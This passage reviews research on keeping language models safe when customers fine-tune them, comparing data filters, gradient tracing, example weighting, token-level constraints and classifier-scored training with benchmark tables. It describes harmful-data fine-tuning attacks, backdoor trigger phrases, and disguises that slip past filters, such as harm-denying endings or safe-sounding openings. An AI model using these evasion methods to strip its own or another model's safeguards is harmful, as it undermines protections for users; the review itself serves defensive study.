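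SEAL did far worse in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*. In the 9:1:1 mixture, it scored 13.03% on HEx-PHI, while the classifier filter scored 83.33%. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two methods used the safe examples, rather than from the choice between a selector and a classifier. SEAL used the safe examples only to train its selector, not in the final training run. The classifier filter appears to have included them in that run, since its AdvBench score on all-harmful data rose from 79% to 99% when the provider had safe data. Training on the unfiltered mixture gave 74% on HEx-PHI, so the safe examples alone could account for most of the difference.

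Even so, 13% is a poor result. SEAL removed 20% of the customer's examples and only 10% were harmful, so a perfect ranking would have removed every harmful one. The classifier filter scored 42% without safe data, although only 5% of the examples in its file were harmful. SEAL may have done poorly because its safe examples were safety instructions while the customer's good data were math problems, so the selector had no safe math to learn from. The model was also small, and Shen and colleagues had found that SEAL helped a 2.8-billion-parameter model less than larger ones. When all the customer's examples were harmful, SEAL scored 8% on both safety tests. No ranking could have worked in that case, because SEAL must keep 80% of the examples whatever they contain.

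SEAL also adds a lot of training time for a service that handles many different files. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning took 16 hours, while SEAL took 14 to 20 hours to train a selector with a smaller model and another 13 to fine-tune on the selected 80% of examples. The provider can reuse the selector only if a customer trains on the same file again.

When the fine-tuning data was harmless, SEAL did no better than random selection. Shen and colleagues took instructions from OpenOrca, another public collection, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 90% that each method selected. The win rate on HEx-PHI was 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random selection. For this test they used a version of Alpaca as the safe data. Training on Alpaca had weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so a selector that learns from such data can't be expected to protect them.

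### Tracing damage through gradients

A gradient gives a provider more to work with when the text looks harmless. He and colleagues had already used gradients to find damaging examples, but computing and storing one for each example is costly. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this cheap enough for about a million examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four blocks of the model's layers, so most of the backward pass through the network is unnecessary. In each of the layers it uses, it shrinks the gradient to a 32-by-32 grid with random projections, which roughly preserve similarity. It then approximates the grid by two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$, and so stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example $z$ and a harmful response $h$ is

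$$s(z,h) = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(h)\bigr)\bigl(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(h)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over those layers. The higher the score, the more closely the two gradients agree.

Reddy and colleagues first tested this on emergent misalignment, using models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by similarity to those answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

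The higher figure is impressive because the method linked code to unrelated harmful advice, but it doesn't show that a provider could have prevented the problem. When the researchers computed the gradients in the original models, before the insecure-code training, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The signal was strong only in a Mistral model that was already misaligned. It also didn't transfer reliably between models. With the misaligned Qwen model and harmful answers from Mistral, the AUC was 0.247, so a filter would have tended to remove the secure code and keep the insecure code. The method looks more useful for tracing a known failure to the customer's data than for screening a new file.

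Screening for a general loss of safety worked better. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and compared each one with 43,469 unsafe responses from a safety dataset. A small Qwen model computed the gradients in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They removed the 20% of examples that scored highest and called the remainder SafeTulu. Then they trained four models on it, with three runs each, and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack success rates were:

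| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge of content | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. The 22% reduction that the paper highlights is the relative drop for Qwen, or about 11 percentage points. Success rates fell by 3 to 7 points for a different attack, which approaches a harmful topic over several turns of conversation. Despite these improvements, GCG still succeeded at least 30% of the time against each of the three smaller models.

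Utility hardly changed. The largest model's accuracy moved from 68.5% to 67.5% on GSM8K and from 29.3% to 31.6% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 52.6% to 58.1%, but the runs on the full dataset varied so much that this may be chance. The models also did not become safer by refusing more in general. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusal rates fell slightly for three models and rose by less than two points for Olmo.

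Removing too much data erased the safety gain. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate fell from 38% to 30% as the removed share rose to 20%, but it was 39% when the share reached 40%. One likely reason is that the score also picks out useful safety data. The 20% filter had already removed about two-fifths of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 on harmful requests. At least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. An example about a crime can resemble an unsafe response in gradient space even when its answer is safe.

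Tulu 3 is a broad collection for general training, so it can lose a fifth of its examples without losing a whole skill. A customer with 2,000 support tickets may not be able to remove as large a share. SafeTulu also reduced the damage but did not come close to eliminating it, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that even the examples a gradient filter would keep can weaken refusals.

### Lowering the pull of harmful examples during training

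Filters decide once, before training, which examples to use. Antibody, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps them all and recalculates their weights at every training step. It starts earlier, however, by changing how the provider aligns the model. The aim is to put the model in a region where harmful examples have small gradients, so that they have little pull when the customer's training begins. Antibody measures how much the loss on known harmful examples could fall within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

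$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Alignment training then reduces this quantity while still teaching the model to refuse. If no small change to the model's weights makes harmful answers much more likely, the first steps of fine-tuning can't either. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that after this training, harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones at the start of fine-tuning, whereas after ordinary alignment they still had a strong influence.

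Small gradients can add up over many steps, so Antibody also weights the examples during fine-tuning. For each prompt $x_i$, it compares the probability of the customer's response $y_i$ with the probability of a stock refusal $y_r$, and converts the results into weights within the batch:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

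The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose a batch has 13 benign examples with a score of 2 and three harmful ones with a score of −2. The harmful examples would get 19% of the total weight under equal weighting, but get about 0.4% under Antibody. As the model learns the customer's task, benign responses become more likely, so the gap should widen.

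The weights depend on the model's tendency to refuse, which harmful data can damage. If that tendency weakens, harmful examples gain weight and weaken it further. Antibody tries to prevent this during alignment by shifting the model a small step toward harmful behavior and training it to refuse even after the shift.

To see what each part contributed, Nguyen and colleagues added them one at a time. They used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K problems and 20% harmful:

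| Defense | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Small harmful gradients | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, with weighted examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| The same, with refusal training after a harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The weights cut harmful answers by two-thirds but lowered math accuracy by about two points. Changes to alignment produced much of the remaining reduction, so the final 1.2% can't be credited to example-level weighting alone. A provider would also have to realign its model to use the full method. Alignment took 5.8 hours instead of one in these experiments, but it is done only once per model. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and that extra time recurs for every customer.

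Antibody did about as well on movie reviews and news articles, but much less well on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. There, 24% of answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 39% without a defense and 11% with Lisa, a method that alternates between customer data and safe data. This was a single run with 100 passes through the data. The long training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because harmful answers stayed below 10% in a separate test of up to 100 passes. Harmful requests may be harder to distinguish from general instructions than from math problems or news articles. High learning rates also weakened the protection.

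Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on files that were up to 25% harmful, and it kept harmful answers below 1.5% throughout. Antibody avoids SEAL's fixed cutoff, but its weights in each batch always add up to 1. If every example in a batch is harmful, Antibody can only shift weight from one harmful example to another, so a fully harmful file would still train the model at full strength.

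## Protecting the opening tokens and the refusal words

An example-level defense gives every token in a response the same weight, but fine-tuning changes some tokens' probabilities more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 openly harmful examples from Qi's 2023 study and compared its token probabilities with the original model's at each position. The probabilities shifted most at the first few tokens of the response, where the model starts to either refuse or comply. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

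Token-level defenses began with this finding. If most of the damage happens at a few token positions, a provider could protect those positions and let the model learn freely from the rest.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also produces the largest gradients at the opening tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat often begins with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the responses in a task dataset usually start with the answer itself, so the model assigns those openings low probability. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained it to write database queries, the attack success rate reached 13.6% within ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. Training on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, gave 22.1% and 25.5%. The researchers suspect that the large early updates also disturb the refusals that start at the same positions.

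### Why the first words matter so much

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of those words, Qi, Panda and colleagues took the base version of the model, which has had no alignment training, and wrote the start of its answers. Without a supplied opening, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting with "I cannot" cut this to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. The base model could already complete a refusal, so alignment training only had to make it start one. Conversely, when the researchers gave the aligned model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time.

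Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why alignment training stops at this shortcut. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts the remaining words well, so they add little loss and the gradients come mainly from the first few tokens. Their proof assumes the model is almost certain of each later token, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, where their bound is too loose to be informative. The measurements therefore support the general idea better than they support the theorem.

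### Holding the first five tokens in place

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of each token in the customer's data. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed an objective that pushes less as a token's probability rises above its original level. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, they compare the model in training with the aligned model it started from:

$$R_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

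The logarithm of this ratio is zero at the start and grows as the model learns the token. The new loss passes the log-ratio through a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out for large values:

$$\ell_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\bigl(\beta_t \log R_t\bigr)$$

The strength $\beta_t$ sets how soon the flattening begins at each position. Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

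$$\nabla \ell_t = -w_t\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{2}{1 + R_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

When training begins, $R_t$ is 1 and so is the weight, whatever the strength. After that, the weight depends on how much likelier the token has become:

| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.5$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 2$ |
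|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times as high | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times as high | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

With a strength of 2, training barely pushes a token's probability past ten times its original value. With 0.1, training is close to normal. The limit matters most for tokens with a low probability under the aligned model, such as the first words of a harmful answer. A probability that starts at 0.5 can at most double, so with a strength of 2 that token's weight never falls below 0.4.

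Qi, Panda and colleagues set the strength to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. This is gentler than masking the first five tokens. Because every weight starts at 1, the first few steps could do damage before the limit takes hold, so they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs, the results were:

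| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
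| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

To check whether the position of the constraint mattered, they also applied the same strength to every token. At a strength of 0.1, the attack success rate after harmful training was 86%. At 2, it was 0.5%, but math accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. A uniform 0.5 came closer to the mixed schedule, with 7.2% attack success and 34.8% math accuracy, but concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens was still slightly better on both measures.

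The gradual start explains most of the gain on harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same ten-step start gave attack success rates of 3.8% on SAMSum and 3.3% on database queries, almost as low as with the constraint. On SAMSum, the constraint without the gradual start barely lowered the rate, which was 23.1%. These results fit Kim and colleagues' argument that poor training settings cause much of the erosion. Against harmful examples, the constraint accounted for most of the reduction. The gradual start alone left the rate at 89%, the constraint alone cut it to 29%, and together they cut it to 4.6%.

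Before the customer's data arrive, a provider can also make refusals depend less on the opening tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model's attack success rate was 2.1% with SAMSum but still 55% with the 100 harmful examples.

### Later tests of the constraint

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested the constrained objective on a newer and smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, under the name Deep Token. It did much worse. The two safety columns below give the share of safe answers, so higher is better:

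| Training data | Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | Deep Token | 35.76% | 51.54% | – | 46.52% |
| All harmful | Classifier filter | 56.36% | 79.23% | – | 47.26% |
| Math, harmful and safe examples (9:1:1) | No defense | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% | 45.56% |
| The same mixture | Deep Token | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% | 36.71% |
| The same mixture | Classifier filter | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% | 45.41% |

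The constraint is weak after the fifth token, where nearly all of a harmful response lies. The strength there is 0.1, so the model learns the harmful text at close to full weight. Alignment had barely changed these later tokens, so the model's protection is mostly at the start of the response. Training on later tokens can weaken that protection too, because the same weights produce every position. A customer who knows about the constraint can also put a harmless sentence before the harmful text.

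*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* attributes the math result to a different cause: the heavy constraint on the opening tokens, which the model needs in order to learn the task. The first words of a solution set its format and often its first step. If the customer's solutions begin in a way that the aligned model finds unlikely, Deep Token limits how much the model learns of that opening while still teaching everything after it. The model may then start in its old style and have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

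Failure to learn the customer's format can't fully explain this, because it should not have reduced the model's general knowledge, yet MMLU accuracy also fell by nine points in the mixed test. Another set of tests gave very different results. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the constraint to the same 1-billion-parameter model and measured 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 46.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 56.0%, which means the model had learned essentially nothing from the math data. Two larger models from the Llama and Gemma families lost no accuracy.

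The method seems fragile, and strengths that work for one model may not work for another. There is no published rule for choosing them for a new model. When *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* repeated the all-harmful test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model for which Qi, Panda and colleagues had chosen their strengths, Deep Token scored 87% on HEx-PHI and 95% on AdvBench. The retest lists the first token's strength as 0.2 instead of 0.5, which would have weakened that token's protection if the runs used that value.

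### Choosing words instead of positions

Wang, Shi and colleagues propose an alternative called PACT, which protects a short list of words wherever they might appear in a response. To find the words, they give harmful requests to an aligned model and record its responses. They then run the aligned model and its base version over the same text and compare the probabilities that the two assign to every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The discrepancy score is the average difference over all requests $x$ and positions $t$:

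$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\bigl[p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr]$$

A high score means alignment made the token more likely in answers to harmful requests. Each model needs its own list of high-scoring tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and the comma.

PACT keeps the $K$ tokens with the highest scores, normally 50, and calls them safety tokens. During the customer's training it adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

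$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in S} q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}, \qquad q_t(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of safety tokens, $T$ is the number of response positions, and $p_t$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the set. The reference probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$ come from the frozen aligned model at the same position, and $\lambda$ is 3. Multiplying by $d(v)$ gives the strongest refusal words the most influence. It also makes the penalty push those words above their share in the aligned model, which may be why some models were safer after PACT training than before.

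The penalty compares probabilities only within the list of 50 words. If $p_t$ is rescaled to sum to 1, as is usual for a KL divergence, the penalty controls how likely the words are relative to each other but not their total probability, so in theory the whole group could become less likely. In practice, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the raw scores of the safety tokens at the first four positions still declined, but stayed much closer to their original values than in ordinary training.

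Harmful training data can also weaken the signal that PACT anchors the customer's model to. At each position, the reference model's scores depend on the customer's prompt and the response so far, and if both are harmful, the reference model becomes less likely to refuse. PACT therefore runs it a second time without the prompt and mixes the two sets of scores. The second run gets more weight when the customer's model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang, Shi and colleagues take as a sign of uncertainty about refusing. At the start of the response, the formula keeps the second run's share between about 27% and 73%, so that run has substantial weight even on harmless examples. The share fades at later positions, which restores the emphasis on the opening tokens.

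The main tests used files of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives task accuracy and, after the slash, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | GSM8K math | Movie-review sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% / 7.0% | 87.2% / 7.0% | 83.2% / 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% / 94.5% | 95.9% / 95.0% | 89.9% / 95.0% |
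| Deep Token | 56.0% / 80.0% | 92.3% / 45.5% | 89.3% / 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% / 29.5% | 92.8% / 20.5% | 89.1% / 13.5% |

PACT was much safer than Deep Token on every task and kept almost all of the math accuracy that Deep Token lost. But the model still answered two to four times as many harmful requests as before. Results for other models on the math file ranged from 0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B. PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

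These tests can't show whether PACT prevents benign-data erosion. The only harmless file was the news data, and ordinary training on it raised the HarmBench rate only from 7% to 8%. PACT brought the rate to 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Wang, Shi and colleagues also didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, which PACT might increase because it promotes words like "cannot".

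The choice of words may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Wang, Shi and colleagues built the method up one part at a time on the news data with 10% harmful examples:

| Version | Accuracy | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Penalty on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| The same, weighted by $d(v)$ | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| The same, with the second reference run | 88.7% | 10.5% |
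| The same, with the fading share | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens gained four points, weighting those tokens gained another 17.5, and the second reference run gained 41. No version combined the second reference run with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so a better reference might work nearly as well without a word list. The restriction also did not improve accuracy here, although its purpose was to leave other words free to adapt.

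Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect an even shorter list: "I", "cannot" and "can't". They penalize any change in these words' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their evidence on harmless data is stronger than PACT's. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 23.7% of requests without the penalty and 2.9% with the penalty on "I" alone. When the model was trained on 100 openly harmful examples, the penalty cut the rate from 62.3% to zero.

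Bach and Tran used a stronger penalty for riskier datasets, but a provider may not know how risky a file is. They measured accuracy in separate runs on commonsense questions with a weak penalty, so the results don't show that one setting achieves both safety and accuracy. They also caution that token constraints alone may not be enough.

### What the word list assumes about refusal

PACT is based on the assumption that a model refuses in a small set of stock words and that keeping those words likely will preserve its refusals. To test this, Wang, Shi and colleagues changed the scores of the 50 safety tokens in the base Qwen model while it answered harmful requests. Raising them cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens did not help. But banning the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Making a model say "I cannot" is enough to produce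 a refusal, but the model could mostly stay safe without any of the listed words. A list drawn from English refusals may also miss refusals in other languages and responses that steer the user toward a safe alternative.

The opening-token account is harder to apply to models that reason before answering. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that the internal state at the first reasoning token already predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse, while the token itself predicted almost nothing. The decision came early, which fits that account, but there was no early refusal word for a defense to protect.

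Other models decide later whether to refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in several poorly aligned reasoning models, internal signs of refusal stayed strong throughout the reasoning, then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. They saw little or no collapse in better-aligned models from the Qwen and Phi families, which Ri and colleagues also tested, so the two findings are compatible. Training can also move the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a conversation before replying. Its probabilities differed from those of an unaligned version mainly during the assessment, and the difference peaked near the token that records the decision. Constraining the first five tokens of such a model's output would mostly miss the tokens where it decides.

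## Weighting segments by a safety classifier's running score

A safety classifier can look for harmful text anywhere in a response, whereas protecting the first five tokens or a list of refusal words requires deciding in advance where the danger is. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (NeurIPS 2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues run a classifier over each response repeatedly, adding a few more words each time. The classifier's changing score determines how strongly the model learns from each segment.

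### The STAR score

Peng and colleagues call the verdict the STAR score, short for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. The classifier reads the prompt $x$ and the response up to token $t$, then produces one logit for "safe" and one for "unsafe". A sigmoid turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \sigma\bigl(z_{\text{safe}}(x, y_{1:t}) - z_{\text{unsafe}}(x, y_{1:t})\bigr)$$

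Equal logits give a score of 0.5. If "safe" leads by 2, the score is 0.88, and if "unsafe" leads by 3, it is 0.05. To limit the number of classifier calls, Peng and colleagues update the score only every $M$ words, normally five, and give the tokens in between the same score.

At each step, the classifier scores the whole response so far, not just the latest five words. In one demonstration, the score for a response to a request for database-hacking code rose during an opening refusal, dropped sharply when the response moved on to harmful code, and rose again during a closing refusal.

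Averages over whole datasets show the same sensitivity. The score stayed near 1 throughout the GSM8K math solutions and near 0 throughout PureBad's harmful responses. When the researchers added the denial of harm that had got past the example-level filter, PureBad's average rose only near the end. A filter relies on the final verdict, so a misleading last sentence can get the whole example accepted. With a running score, that sentence doesn't change the scores of earlier segments.

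PureBad's low scores at the very start probably reflect mostly the prompt, because the first five words of a harmful answer may contain nothing harmful. This keeps the training weight low on the opening tokens of a harmful answer, but it could also lower the weight on a harmless answer to an alarming question. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests for this by pairing the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. If the classifier's score depends on the response, it should be nearly the same both times.

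### From score to loss

The training method, STAR-DSS (for "dynamic safety shaping"), uses the score $s_k$ of each segment $k$ to balance two goals:

$$L = \sum_k \sum_{t \in k} \Bigl[ s_k\bigl(-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) + \lambda(1-s_k)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the customer's text. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the aligned model's predictions, and $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets the strength of this penalty. A score near 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a score near 0 leaves almost only the penalty.

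Suppose a response gives good advice, then explains something harmful, then returns to good advice, and the classifier scores the three segments 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. The loss has a simple minimum if training can adjust each position separately and runs until it stops improving. A token whose probability was $q$ in the aligned model ends at the value $p$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{\lambda(1-s)\,p}$$

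For a token that starts at 5%, this gives:

| Segment | Score | Weight on imitation | Weight on penalty | Token's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First advice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | Nearly 100% |
| Harmful passage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Second advice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Nearly 100% |

The model learns both pieces of advice almost as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. It also learns a little of the harmful passage, whose tokens become more than three times as likely. Their probability would end at 7% with a score of 0.01 and at 60% if the classifier were undecided and gave a score of 0.5, so the classifier needs to be confident as well as correct. These figures only illustrate the balance between the two terms, because real training stops earlier and all positions share the same weights.

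At the first training step, the penalty has no effect because the model is still identical to the aligned one. The harmful passage influences that update at a tenth of the usual strength. The penalty then grows as the model drifts from the aligned one.

The penalty also doesn't teach the model to refuse, because it preserves what the aligned model would predict after reading the harmful text so far, which may not be a refusal. Wang, Shi and colleagues addressed this problem in PACT by adding a second reference run, but STAR-DSS has no equivalent.

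### Results against plain filtering

Peng and colleagues compared STAR-DSS with a filter that used the same classifier, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which originally gave safe answers to 75.45% of HEx-PHI and 90.19% of AdvBench. After fine-tuning, the shares were:

| Customer's data | Safe data added | HEx-PHI, filter | HEx-PHI, STAR-DSS | AdvBench, filter | AdvBench, STAR-DSS |
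|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | No | 56.36% | 72.12% | 79.23% | 89.42% |
| Math, 5% harmful | No | 41.82% | 85.45% | 55.19% | 95.00% |
| All harmful | Yes | 91.52% | 93.03% | 99.23% | 99.62% |
| Nine parts math, one part harmful | Yes | 83.33% | 86.06% | 94.23% | 97.50% |

On wholly harmful data, STAR-DSS gained 16 percentage points on HEx-PHI and 10 on AdvBench. The paper's headline figure of 20.41% is the average of the two relative gains. When the customer's data was mostly benign and the provider added trusted safe data, the advantage shrank to about three points on each test, which on HEx-PHI is nine requests out of 330. The safe examples restore most refusals on their own, so either defense has less to fix.

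The largest gap, about 40 points, came with mostly benign data without added safe examples. This case matters because it is the careless customer's. Peng and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on this same test, which favors their method, but that can't explain much of the gap because every value they tried from 0.25 to 1 gave at least 82% on HEx-PHI. STAR-DSS also reached 36.4% accuracy on math, about two points above the filter. Some of the safety gain may come from the penalty, which the filter lacks, rather than from scoring segments separately.

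Another test varied the share of harmful data. HEx-PHI scores stayed between 92% and 94% as the share rose from 0% to 80%, then fell to 72% at 100%. The rest of the data seems to have been trusted safe examples, because the scores at 80% are identical to those in the table's third row. The drop at 100% therefore probably came more from losing the safe examples than from adding harmful ones.

Some models ended up safer than they began. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 62% to 80% on HEx-PHI after training only on harmful examples. A penalty that pulls a model toward its original behavior can't explain an 18-point gain in safety over the original.

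### Other models, classifiers and disguises

In the all-harmful test, Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety scores stayed within a point of the original on both benchmarks. Peng and colleagues also tested small models from Google, IBM and Alibaba, and report that STAR-DSS restored their safety to near its original level.

Changing the classifier made surprisingly little difference:

| Classifier | Harmful examples missed | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
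|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 3% | 72.12% | 89.42% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 3% | 72.12% | 85.58% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 15% | 69.09% | 87.88% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 18% | 75.45% | 90.19% |

The classifier that missed the most harmful examples produced the safest model, although Peng and colleagues write that safety follows the classifier's miss rate. Used as a plain filter, the same classifier had given only 41% and 56% on the two tests. The miss rate is measured on complete responses, so it may be a poor guide to a method that mostly scores partial ones. The scores in the last row are also worth rechecking because they match the original model's to two decimal places on both tests.

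The researchers then disguised the harmful data in three ways. They compared STAR-DSS with a different method each time, and the table gives the HEx-PHI score followed by the AdvBench score:

| Disguise | Comparison method | Comparison scores | STAR-DSS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ending that denies any harm | Plain filter | 3.63% / 14.81% | 70.91% / 84.62% |
| A safe-sounding opening | Deep Token | 5.76% / 0.96% | 78.18% / 91.92% |
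| A trigger phrase in the prompt | No defense | 30.91% / 38.08% | 89.70% / 98.85% |

STAR-DSS handled the first two disguises about as well as undisguised harmful data. The safe-sounding opening uses up the five tokens that Deep Token constrains most, while a running score can fall whenever the harmful text begins. The trigger test is harder to interpret because the customer's data included safe examples, which paired harmful prompts with refusals when the trigger was absent. The test also compared STAR-DSS with no defense, rather than with a filter, which might have done well too.

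Peng and colleagues attacked the finished model by starting its answer with a phrase that agreed to a harmful request and letting it continue. Under this attack, the original model gave a safe answer 13% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained with STAR-DSS. The STAR-DSS model had also trained on safe data, which may explain some of the improvement.

### An independent test

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, ran STAR-DSS as one of several competitors to their own defense, which repairs a model after fine-tuning. They trained on about 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and used a classifier to count harmful answers to requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset:

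| Model and task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, STAR-DSS | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, movie reviews | 11.4% | 1.2% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 14.3% | 1.6% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 12.3% | 1.7% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 4.7% | 1.2% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, movie reviews | 3.2% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
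| Mistral-7B, movie reviews | 49.4% | 7.4% | 95.2% | 60.8% |

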